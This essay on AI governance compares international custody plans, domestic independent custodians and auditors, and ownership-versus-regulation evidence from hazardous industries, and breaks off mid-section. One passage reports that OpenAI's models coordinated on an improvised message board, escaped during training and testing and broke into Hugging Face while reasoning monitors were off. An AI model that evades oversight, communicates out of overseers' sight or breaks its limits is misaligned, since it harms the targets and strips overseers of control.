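When copies of a model's weights are in several countries, no single government can control all of them. Supporters of international custody therefore want countries to give some or all of the five powers to a jointly run body before a very dangerous model exists. The United States proposed something similar for atomic energy in 1946.

### The plan that failed in 1946

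The Acheson-Lilienthal report, which a State Department committee published that March, rejected the idea of banning atomic bombs and relying on inspectors to enforce the ban. The same mines and plants can supply material for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors would have had to guess what each country intended, and a country could change its mind after they left.

The report instead proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every plant capable of producing bomb material. Countries could do safer work, such as research with isotopes, under licence. This monopoly would have made cheating easier to spot, since any mine the authority didn't control would be illegal, whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, its rivals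 would do the same.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations in June, added penalties for violators and insisted that no country could veto them. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and the controls set up later, and it refused to give up its veto. It was also secretly building its own bomb. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but without Soviet agreement the plan never took effect.

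Stalin might have rejected any plan. But an AI agreement would raise the same problem of who goes first, because the leading country would have to give up its lead before it knew the controls worked, and the others would have to stop before they caught up.

### Inspecting, building or forbidding

Proposals for AI borrow from several later institutions, and they differ in how much power countries would hand over.

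| Proposal | Precedent | What countries would hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | International Atomic Energy Agency (1957) | Information and access to data centres |
| Joint development | CERN, the European physics laboratory (1954); Intelsat, a satellite consortium (1964) | All five powers over the largest models |
| Prohibition | Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | The power to train large models |

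Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University combines inspection with joint development in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which he wrote in 2024 and posted in July 2025. He describes four institutions:

1. Domestic regulation. Each country regulates its own developers, beginning with risk assessments before training and perhaps ending with official approval before release.
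2. An International AI Agency. It checks that each country's regulation meets a common standard, and it also promotes research and shares the benefits of AI.
3. A Secure Chips Agreement. Countries whose regulation the agency hasn't certified can't import advanced chips.
4. A partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, which trains frontier models at heavily guarded sites.

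At every stage, the reward for joining is access to chips. That should be a strong incentive for a country that has to import them, but a much weaker one for the United States, whose companies design most of them, or for China, which is developing its own supply. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to a UN scientific panel cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The agency's main incentive would therefore be weakest in the two countries that have most of the chips.

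Inspection also can't stop a determined government. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Most people still consider the treaty a success, because it probably kept the number of nuclear states low. If a single uncontrollable AI system could cause a global catastrophe, an AI inspection agency with the same record would have failed.

### An Intelsat for AGI

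The most detailed plan for building AGI jointly is Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a note by the philosopher William MacAskill. He models the project on Intelsat, whose members voted in proportion to their investment. The United States began with about 61% of the vote. CERN would be a less suitable model because it gives each member country one vote and publishes its results, whereas this project would be secret and would need American support.

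MacAskill's project would have nine founders. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The others are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan wouldn't be a founder but could invest as "Chinese Taipei". Any other country, including China, could join later by buying equity.

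The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and would own the resulting models. Members would agree not to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP outside the project without its approval. They would also have to let the project verify that they weren't building something that could automate much of AI research. The project could adjust the limit as algorithms improved. Countries that stayed out but respected the limit would get a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade.

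MacAskill wants this monopoly mainly so that the project would be able to pause for a few months if AI began to improve itself very quickly. He also wants to prevent any one country from controlling superintelligence, but whether his plan would do that depends on its voting rules.

### Who would win a vote?

The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to new members and companies. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds:

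United States + eight other founders = 52 + 15 = 67%, against a requirement of 66.7%

The founders therefore have just enough votes to pass a major decision if they all agree. An average founder other than the United States has about 1.9% of the vote, so if one dissented, the United States would need votes from non-founders. Nothing can pass without the United States, since everyone else together has only 48%. Blocking a major decision that the United States wants takes more than 33.3%. The non-founders together have 33%, so they would need at least one founder to join them.

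This assumes that all the equity carries votes, but companies' equity doesn't. If companies bought the whole 23% and it dropped out of the count, the American share would be:

52 ÷ (100 − 23) = 67.5%

The United States could then make major decisions alone. It would reach two-thirds once companies had bought 22 of the 23 points. The same could happen in the early years, before anyone had bought the equity, because the draft treaty doesn't specify whether unsold shares count.

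MacAskill's summary of the plan guards against this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree to any major decision. The United States would then need the support of five of the other eight founders, and any four founders could block a decision. But the draft treaty in his appendix mentions only the weighted vote. Leaving out the founders' vote increases American control more than moving a few points of equity would.

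Major decisions include which company builds AGI, what principles the AI must follow, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights. Starting or pausing a training run isn't on the list, so the United States could apparently decide to do either, within a safety policy that two-thirds of the votes had approved. Enforcing the treaty is on the list, so the United States could veto any action against itself.

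The arrangement in the draft treaty is closer to American custody with foreign observers than to international custody. If the founders' vote were restored, the allies would share real control over release, but not over training. Even observers would be useful, because a president who wanted to train a secret loyalty into the system would have to hide it from foreign officials whose countries it threatened.

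MacAskill acknowledges in a footnote that the plan underrepresents most of the world's people, but he doubts that the United States would accept less influence. He also thinks the allies could bargain outside the voting system. For instance, the Netherlands could threaten to withhold the lithography machines that only ASML makes. That threat would probably worry US officials more than losing the Dutch vote, but it would weaken once the project had most of the chips it needed.

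### Split weights and shared switches

The project would encrypt its model weights and give each founder a share of the key. MacAskill suggests Shamir's secret sharing, a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two founders together should be able to recover it. The project picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each founder one point on it. The first gets (1, 10) and the second gets (2, 13). Any two founders can work out the line from their points and so find the key, but a single point reveals nothing about the key because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. To require six founders out of nine, the project would replace the line with a suitable curve. Real systems use very large numbers and a different kind of arithmetic, but the principle is the same.

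This would protect a stored copy very well. It would protect a model in use less well, because the chips need the unlocked weights to run it, and half of the project's computing power would be in the United States. Secure hardware could make those weights harder to copy, but once the founders had unlocked a model, the government that controlled the building would have a good chance of keeping it.

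The data centres would also have kill switches available to the leaders of every founding country. In principle, the prime minister of New Zealand could help shut down AGI in Texas, regardless of any vote. MacAskill thinks the United States might refuse this, and mentions a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. A founder with few chips could then protest but would have little power to stop the project.

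MacAskill favors the project only tentatively. He worries about bureaucracy, the concentration of power and how unusual the arrangement would be. He has become more hesitant since writing the note, because he now thinks it more likely that AI improving its own software will have a fairly modest effect and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. Either outcome would make a monopoly less necessary and strengthen the case for regulated private companies.

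### A treaty against superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty that would stop everyone, including any international project, from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. The draft treaty defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

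| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden, apart from exceptions such as medical technology |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Forbidden |

The limit is a thousand times lower than MacAskill's, and GPT-4 exceeded it twentyfold. People could go on using models that already exist. Companies could also keep their chips, but anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to put it in a declared facility within 120 days and let inspectors in. A set of 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would notice the rule. Scher and colleagues chose that number by working out what a hidden cluster could do. With efficient methods, an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second:

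16 chips × 10^15 operations a second × 630,000 seconds ≈ 10^22 FLOP

That is about a week. The same cluster would need two years to reach 10^24.

Better algorithms would weaken these limits, as they weaken any compute threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. Inspectors would eventually have to check home computers. The treaty therefore also restricts research into better training methods, which is its most intrusive part. Scher and colleagues think that perhaps tens of thousands of people at most have the relevant skills, and that governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

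The United States and China would initially make up the treaty's Executive Council, and each could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the inspections. If a country broke the rules, the others would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could move on to other ways of disrupting its project. Gathering chips in known places makes them easier to disable, according to the proposal. It doesn't give examples, but a cyberattack or an air strike would seem to qualify.

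Scher and colleagues concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to sign an agreement. They want a text ready in case that changes, and suggest starting with smaller steps that build trust.

### What governments had offered by December 2026

Governments discussed AI often in 2026 but gave no international body any of the five powers. In July all 193 UN members met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In consultations beforehand, governments ranked building their own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. That month 29 countries signed an agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed and wants to host. According to Tanner and colleagues, the United States was building its own coalition around chips and minerals, which had 24 signatories.

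Twenty-one countries and the European Commission called in September for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Neither the United States nor China joined them, as The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) noted. Altman and Amodei both told the Security Council on 23 September that they wanted international cooperation. Amodei's suggestions included a system for states to verify what frontier models can do, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

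The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The developers that signed it promise to have ways of shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". All the signatories want faster warnings about serious incidents. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies. By the next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine of each. It added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and dropped the Japanese company Sakana AI. The Dutch text also adds verification to the Canadian text's sentence on urgent priorities.

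*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the declaration, but Google, Meta, China and the United States didn't. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did take part in the discussions. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked enforcement power. That criticism seems fair, since a developer that promises to install a switch still decides when to use it.

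In September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that isolated pauses that nobody can verify would not solve the problem (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, he urged countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, 2026), so his successor will have to pursue it. Even if countries met the deadline, the framework he describes would be closer to Belfield's inspection agency than to a joint project or a ban.

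### Delay, hidden chips and vetoes

A year is very little time to negotiate a treaty. The 1991 agreement to reduce American and Soviet nuclear arsenals took nine years of intermittent talks, and Belfield expects his institutions to take years or decades. Negotiators can move faster if they leave out the hardest part. In 1963, after years of failing to agree a complete ban on nuclear tests, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed a partial one in under two weeks. They did so by still allowing underground tests, which were hard to detect. A quick AI treaty could likewise cover only the largest data centres at first, but it would have to cover smaller ones as algorithms improved.

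Cheating is harder to detect under a lower compute limit, because it takes fewer chips. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They aren't sure about 1,000, and expect fewer than 100 to be difficult. At the speed they assume, 1,000 hidden H100s would reach their limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days but would need more than 30 years to reach MacAskill's 10^27. His rule is therefore much easier to verify, but it allows far more capable models outside the project.

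Both plans have the advantage that the Acheson-Lilienthal report saw in owning all the mines. A large undeclared cluster would break the draft treaty whatever its owner was doing with it, so inspectors wouldn't need to prove that someone was training a forbidden model. At declared sites, inspectors would still have to check how people used the chips. Scher and colleagues think chips that can reliably report this are two to five years away, and would keep inspectors at the sites until then.

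Vetoes would sometimes make the world safer, because a training run wouldn't happen if American and Chinese inspectors disagreed about it. But a disagreement about punishing a violator protects the violator, which is why Baruch wanted to abolish the veto. A veto could also weaken the limits on training. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body can change a compute threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. If a new algorithm made small training runs dangerous, either Washington or Beijing could bring back the old limit by withholding approval.

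The United States and China could still punish each other outside the council, as Scher and colleagues expect them to do as a last resort. This makes the treaty less dependent on votes, but a false accusation could then start a war.

### Authoritarian members and a world government

A treaty that excludes China leaves out the country most likely to race against its members, but including China gives an authoritarian government some control over AI. MacAskill lets China buy equity but keeps it out of the founding group, whereas Scher and colleagues give it a veto. The veto is easier to accept in their plan because the treaty body can forbid models but has none of its own to misuse. China could stop American research but would not gain an American superintelligence. The treaty would also give every member an official reason to watch its AI researchers, and some governments would use that against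 people they already disliked. Scher and colleagues accept that this could happen, but they expect more danger from the present course, in which perhaps one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence.

A joint project creates a greater danger, because it would have the superintelligence. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if the first project to build AGI improved it so quickly that nobody else could keep up. The project could automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries and stop them from building anything similar. Whoever governed the project would in effect govern the world. Forethought calls this speculative and doesn't claim it is the most likely outcome.

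If an international project went ahead, Forethought would want several democracies in charge, since each would have a reason to resist if another turned authoritarian. It doesn't want a global democracy, partly because the United States would never agree to one. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join such a project. The members would have to agree in advance how many votes each country gets, because otherwise a country could create millions of digital citizens and outvote the rest.

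But a coalition would be harder for outsiders to stop. Forethought points out that a government can seize a company that becomes too powerful, and that other countries can threaten a government, perhaps by cutting off its chips. A coalition with the strongest armies and the whole chip supply chain would have much less to fear from outsiders. Its members would have to restrain one another, but under MacAskill's draft treaty one of them has most of the votes.

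Forethought's remedy is to make the first arrangement temporary. MacAskill's treaty would expire five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever came first, and the members would then negotiate a permanent one. Intelsat successfully replaced its temporary agreement in 1973 with a permanent one that limited any member to 40% of the votes, and the United States gave up its majority. But the United States still needed other countries to buy satellite services and exchange calls with it. Five years after AGI, a country that controlled most of the project might not need the others, and it would then have little reason to accept a smaller share.

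## The case for independent custodians and auditors

A country can also divide power over frontier models at home, without a treaty. Supporters of independent custody argue that neither a company nor a president can be trusted to decide alone. A company loses money every week that a finished model sits unreleased, and a president may want to punish a critic or do an ally a favor. Supporters therefore want someone who gains nothing from the decision to hold at least a veto.

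### Four ways to divide the power

One candidate is a public agency modeled on a central bank. Governors of the US Federal Reserve serve staggered 14-year terms, and a president can dismiss them only "for cause". The Fed also covers its own expenses, so Congress can't cut its funding through the annual budget. Like a licensing agency, an AI agency built this way would take control of model releases and shutdowns away from companies, but it would also keep the White House from having that control. CAISI has no such protection, which is why officials could tell it to pause its public reports.

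An AI agency would be harder to judge than a central bank. Outsiders can judge the Fed against its 2% inflation target, but nobody has a comparable measure of a model's danger, so an AI agency could be much too strict or too lax for years before anyone could prove it. Its members might also lose their legal protection from dismissal. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of two independent boards while they fought their dismissals in court, though it set the Fed apart as "uniquely structured". In September 2026 Trump said he might create a 10-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). That board won't be independent of him if he can appoint and dismiss all its members.

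Another design gives a trust or foundation the right to choose some or all of a company's directors. Directors hire and fire the chief executive, so the trust gains influence over all five powers without directly holding any. A foundation can also veto releases itself, as OpenAI's can.

Governments could instead license private firms to check developers, much as they license accountants. A verifier that only writes reports gains none of the five powers, but if a developer needs the verifier's certificate to release a model, the verifier can veto the release. Private firms could pay experts more than a government agency can, and could compete to invent better tests. However, they might also compete for developers' business by making their tests easier to pass.

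The last design requires several bodies to approve a release or a shutdown. MacAskill would split the key to stored weights among governments, but the keyholders in this design could be the company, a public agency and an independent trust in one country. The machines that run the model would not load it without enough digital signatures from the keyholders. This works only on machines that check for signatures, so the rules would have to bar the company from keeping an unlocked copy of the weights.

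Suppose each of three keyholders judges a model correctly four times out of five, and they make their mistakes independently:

| Rule for release | Chance of approving a dangerous model | Chance of blocking a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 20% | 20% |
| Two of three must approve | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| All three must approve | 0.8% | 48.8% |

Requiring all three keyholders to approve a model nearly eliminates dangerous approvals but blocks about half of the safe models. Requiring two of the three lets through fewer dangerous models and blocks fewer safe ones than relying on a single judge. But if all three rely on the same summary from the company, they will tend to make the same mistakes and be little better than one. A reasonable compromise would let any keyholder halt a model for a few days but require two to release it or keep it off. Hastings-Woodhouse's pause protocols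 work similarly.

### Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation

No frontier developer is known to use a multi-key system of this kind, but two have outside bodies with rights over their boards. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that ordinary company law makes directors answer to stockholders, while much of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. Anthropic therefore gave a trust a special class of stock that elects directors. The trust could initially choose one of five directors, rising in stages to three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

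The trust can also remove the directors it elects, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to go public. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees. Existing trustees now choose new ones in consultation with the company, and none of them has a financial stake in it, according to Anthropic.

The trustees can't stop a release themselves. According to Popular AI, the filing denies them authority over daily management or strategy, so they would have to persuade or replace the directors. They could also lose a dispute with the founders, who will keep a majority of the general shareholder vote. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the founders' special share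 disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in the company that holds it, while the trust's share has no expiry date. The trust will therefore probably matter more once the founders have left.

OpenAI's foundation has more direct power. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, only the foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission of benefiting humanity, not stockholders' profits.

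The committee has used its authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally asked for two delays and that its requests for information had held up other models, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring. The group also found no public evidence that the foundation had staff to oversee the company, and the committee's members work part-time. OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised board since May, before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI didn't realize its own models were responsible for the break-in until a week later, after Hugging Face had gone public. It isn't known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. A veto over releases wouldn't have helped much, since the agents escaped during training and testing.

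The foundation also has a financial conflict that Anthropic's trustees lack. At the restructuring, it owned 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, so a long delay could cost it billions. Every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board at that time. The attorneys general required a second foundation-only director within a year, and the OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, who will attend the company's board meetings only as an observer. Christiano was also one of Anthropic's first five trustees and has worked at CAISI. These overlapping roles suggest that few people know enough to supervise a frontier developer, though they aren't evidence of bias.

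### Illinois and the White House Accord

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Under its law, SB 315, a large developer must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028 or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of documents it has published, according to Wilson Sonsini. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law also has rules on auditors' conflicts of interest and on publishing the reports.

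This gives an outsider much better information than the California and New York laws do. But the law largely requires the developer to write a safety framework and follow it, so an honest auditor could give a good report to a company that carefully followed a weak plan. The auditor also judges only whether the company has "substantially complied", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

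The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
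3. An external auditor or evaluator independently assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The accord had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some in December. By 31 December 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. They could also start work a month before there are any minimum standards to audit.

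*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", while Amodei called it only "a start". Amodei's description seems right. The accord could improve how companies manage risk, but an auditor who found something alarming would report it to a committee of the company's own board.

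### Five tests of independence

A custodian's independence depends on who appoints it, pays it and can dismiss it, and its usefulness depends on who sees the raw evidence and who can stop a release. The table uses these criteria to compare the existing bodies and plausible versions of the designs that nobody has built.

| Custodian | Who appoints? | Who pays? | Who can dismiss? | Who sees the raw evidence? | Who can stop a release? |
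|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulated agency (proposed) | President and Senate, for long terms | Developers, through a levy fixed by law | President, for misconduct only | Agency staff | The agency |
| Anthropic's trust | Existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic | Presumably Anthropic; trustees own no shares | Trustees can decline to re-elect a colleague; stockholders may be able to change the trust | Mainly the company and its board | The company and its board, not the trustees |
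| OpenAI's foundation | Its own board | Its stake in OpenAI, which also supplies services | Its own board, with state attorneys general supervising | The committee's chair gets the safety information that the company's board gets | The safety committee |
| Illinois auditor | The developer | The developer | The developer, by choosing someone else next year | The auditor | The developer |
| Accord auditor | The developer | The developer | The developer | Whoever the developer allows | The developer |
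| Several keyholders (proposed) | A different body for each | Separate budgets | No single official | Every keyholder, if the design is to work | Enough keyholders acting together |

The private auditors do worst because the developer controls their next contract. An insulated agency does well on every test, but only if its legal protections hold.

### When the checker changes who pays

Credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds, provide unusually good evidence on whether it matters who pays an evaluator. Agencies originally charged the investors who used the ratings. Moody's began charging the borrowers in 1970, but Standard & Poor's waited until 1974, so for about four years the two companies rated many of the same bonds while borrowers paid Moody's and investors paid Standard & Poor's.

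Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared bond ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* While Standard & Poor's still charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After it started charging borrowers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase came in bonds with larger expected fees or weaker credit, where an agency had the most to gain from being generous. Rating agencies depend on their reputation for accuracy, but that evidently wasn't enough to cancel out the effect of the fees.

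Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In an experiment on a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors.

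Illinois could copy most of this before 2028. Developers would still pay for the audits, but through a state fund. A state office would assign the auditors, so developers couldn't reward a lenient one with another contract. The office would also recheck some of the auditors' work. The state would first need several competent auditors to choose from.

Rechecking is also harder with AI than with smoke. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that no agreed methods exist for evaluating loss of control, or even hacking and biological capabilities. Auditors could still check a good deal without such methods. For example, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitors of models' written reasoning didn't run during the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. An auditor with access to the logs could have found that out.

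### Holding out against a government

A trust has no police force, so it may not be able to refuse a determined government. OpenAI's board couldn't even resist the company's employees. It had the legal power to fire Altman in November 2023, but it gave in when nearly all of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft (Fortune, 2026). A president can also use export controls, government contracts and prosecutors. Anthropic's trust had no power to refuse the Fable 5 order.

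Supporters can reply that courts and central banks have no armies either, and governments usually obey them. Open defiance is risky because investors sell, officials resign and voters notice. Without an independent custodian, a president who wants to misuse a model might need only a private phone call to a friendly chief executive. If an independent body must agree, the president has to persuade it, dismiss someone or break the law, all of which are harder to keep secret. The OpenAI revolt also showed how much power employees have, and they might use it to defend a custodian they trusted.

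This is a good reply in ordinary times but a weaker one in an emergency, when a president can claim that there is no time to argue and the courts may take months to rule otherwise. It also works better for some powers than for others. A government can shut a model down without the custodian's help, if necessary by cutting off the electricity. Using a model in secret is harder if the machines require a second signature to load it, because officials would have to coerce a keyholder or get engineers to remove the check. That would take time and involve people who might talk, unless the president could replace the keyholder overnight.

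## Does state control lower accident risk? Evidence from other hazardous industries

Supporters of state custody usually assume that frontier models would cause fewer accidents under public control. They often confuse the claim that state regulation makes a dangerous industry safer with the claim that state ownership does. The good safety record of US airlines is evidence only for regulation, because the government regulates them but doesn't own any.

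No government has openly run a project to build a frontier model, so nobody can directly compare AI accidents under public and private ownership. The evidence has to come from older industries, such as nuclear power, mining and water supply.

### Why the owner might matter

A company that skips maintenance keeps the savings, and limited liability means that other people bear most of the losses from a severe accident. A government department has no shareholders, so it can, in principle, spend money on precautions that will never pay for themselves.

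But penalties have less effect on public bodies, and *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro 2016) explains why. A regulator can fine a private company heavily or close it. If it fines a city's waterworks, the residents it is trying to protect pay the fine, and it can't close the city's only waterworks. *Environmental Regulation* (Teodoro and Konisky 2015), a shorter account of the same research, points out that the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly threaten to put the US Navy out of business.

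Public managers can also find it harder to pay for safety. A company can often pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, while a public manager may first need politicians to approve a rate increase. Public agencies also have political allies who can help them when they lose in court. After the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court decisions over its Tellico Dam, Congress granted it an exemption.

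A government can also classify information about an accident, and it may end up regulating itself. China's coal ministry was once responsible for both raising output and keeping miners safe, according to *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015). A minister with both responsibilities will find it harder to close an unsafe mine that is meeting its production target.

### What regulation achieves

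The best evidence reviewed here that regulation prevents accidents comes from American nuclear licensing, and it is suggestive at most. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) found that reactors whose operating licence reviews took 1% longer had about 0.4% fewer reported safety incidents a month, after controlling for reactor design, age, and economic and political conditions.

Reviews averaged 21 months for reactors licensed before a 1971 court ruling that required the regulator to do its own study of environmental effects, and 46 months for reactors still awaiting a license when the ruling came. If Benson's relationship holds across that range, the longer reviews would be associated with about 27% fewer incidents.

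These were minor incidents, and Benson warns that the data can't show that the reviews caused the difference. A careful utility might take longer to answer the regulator's questions and also run its plant better. But an earlier study by Cohen, whose work Benson builds on, makes the causal explanation more believable. Cohen found in 1979 that construction permit reviews took 11 months longer when there were objections about preventing or containing accidents, while procedural objections made no measurable difference. So the regulators seem to have spent much of the extra time on real safety questions.

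Governments have also loosened their control over some dangerous industries. edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger* describes a study of airlines and railways in the United States and nuclear power in Britain. The researchers found no widespread safety lapses after deregulation, and long-term safety improved in the two transport industries. But in American transport, the government mostly gave up control over prices and routes and kept its safety inspectors. The British case is closer to a test of ownership, because Britain sold its newer nuclear stations to private investors in 1996.

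### Public and private plants under the same law

Konisky and Teodoro tried to isolate the effect of ownership by studying American industries in which public and private owners do much the same work under the same rules. They used records on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and on 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned about 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities. They controlled for differences between states and years, past violations, and local poverty, income and unemployment.

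| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Approximate size of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plant or hospital out of compliance during the year | 9% more likely | 1 percentage point |
| Plant or hospital with a high-priority violation | 20% more likely | 1 percentage point |
| Plant or hospital fined after a violation | 20% less likely | 5 percentage points |
| Health violations at a water utility | 14% more | 0.02 a year |
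| Monitoring violations at a water utility | 29% more | 0.18 a year |

Some of these gaps are small in absolute terms. About 11 in 100 of the plants and hospitals were out of compliance in a given year, so a 9% increase means roughly one more in 100. When Konisky and Teodoro added every other type of large air polluter, the difference in compliance was no longer statistically significant. They think this is because the added facilities were too varied to compare well.

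Fu, Liu and Swallow, in *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership*, also found more health violations at publicly owned water systems, but fewer failures to monitor and report. The second finding is awkward for Konisky and Teodoro, who regard monitoring failures as the better sign of how well a utility is managed, since a utility can take its samples on time even if it has to draw its water from a dirty river.

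The economists Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson studied the Clean Water Act in six states between 1997 and 2016. The University of Kansas' *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ* summarizes their results for 728 private and 1,787 government-owned facilities. Government facilities committed fewer violations after an enforcement action, while private ones showed no significant change. We would expect the opposite if penalties had little effect on public bodies. Perhaps public managers fear bad publicity more than companies fear a fine they can treat as a business expense.

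Their results also differ between kinds of public facility. City sewage plants broke pollution limits more often than private facilities but were more diligent about reporting, and regulators took action against them more often. Other government facilities, such as public hospitals and power plants, broke the limits less often than private ones and received less attention from regulators.

This evidence suggests that a public body will respond to a regulator that acts against it, but that regulators are sometimes reluctant to act. It doesn't show that one kind of owner is reliably safer. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* reports that Konisky doesn't treat his results as a simple argument for privatization, which he says can bring other problems, such as a loss of accountability. Violations such as late water samples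 are also far less serious than a catastrophe.

### Do profits make nuclear plants more dangerous?

Around 2000, American utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers. Regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs, but the new owners had to sell at market prices, and some policymakers feared that they would neglect safety to save money.

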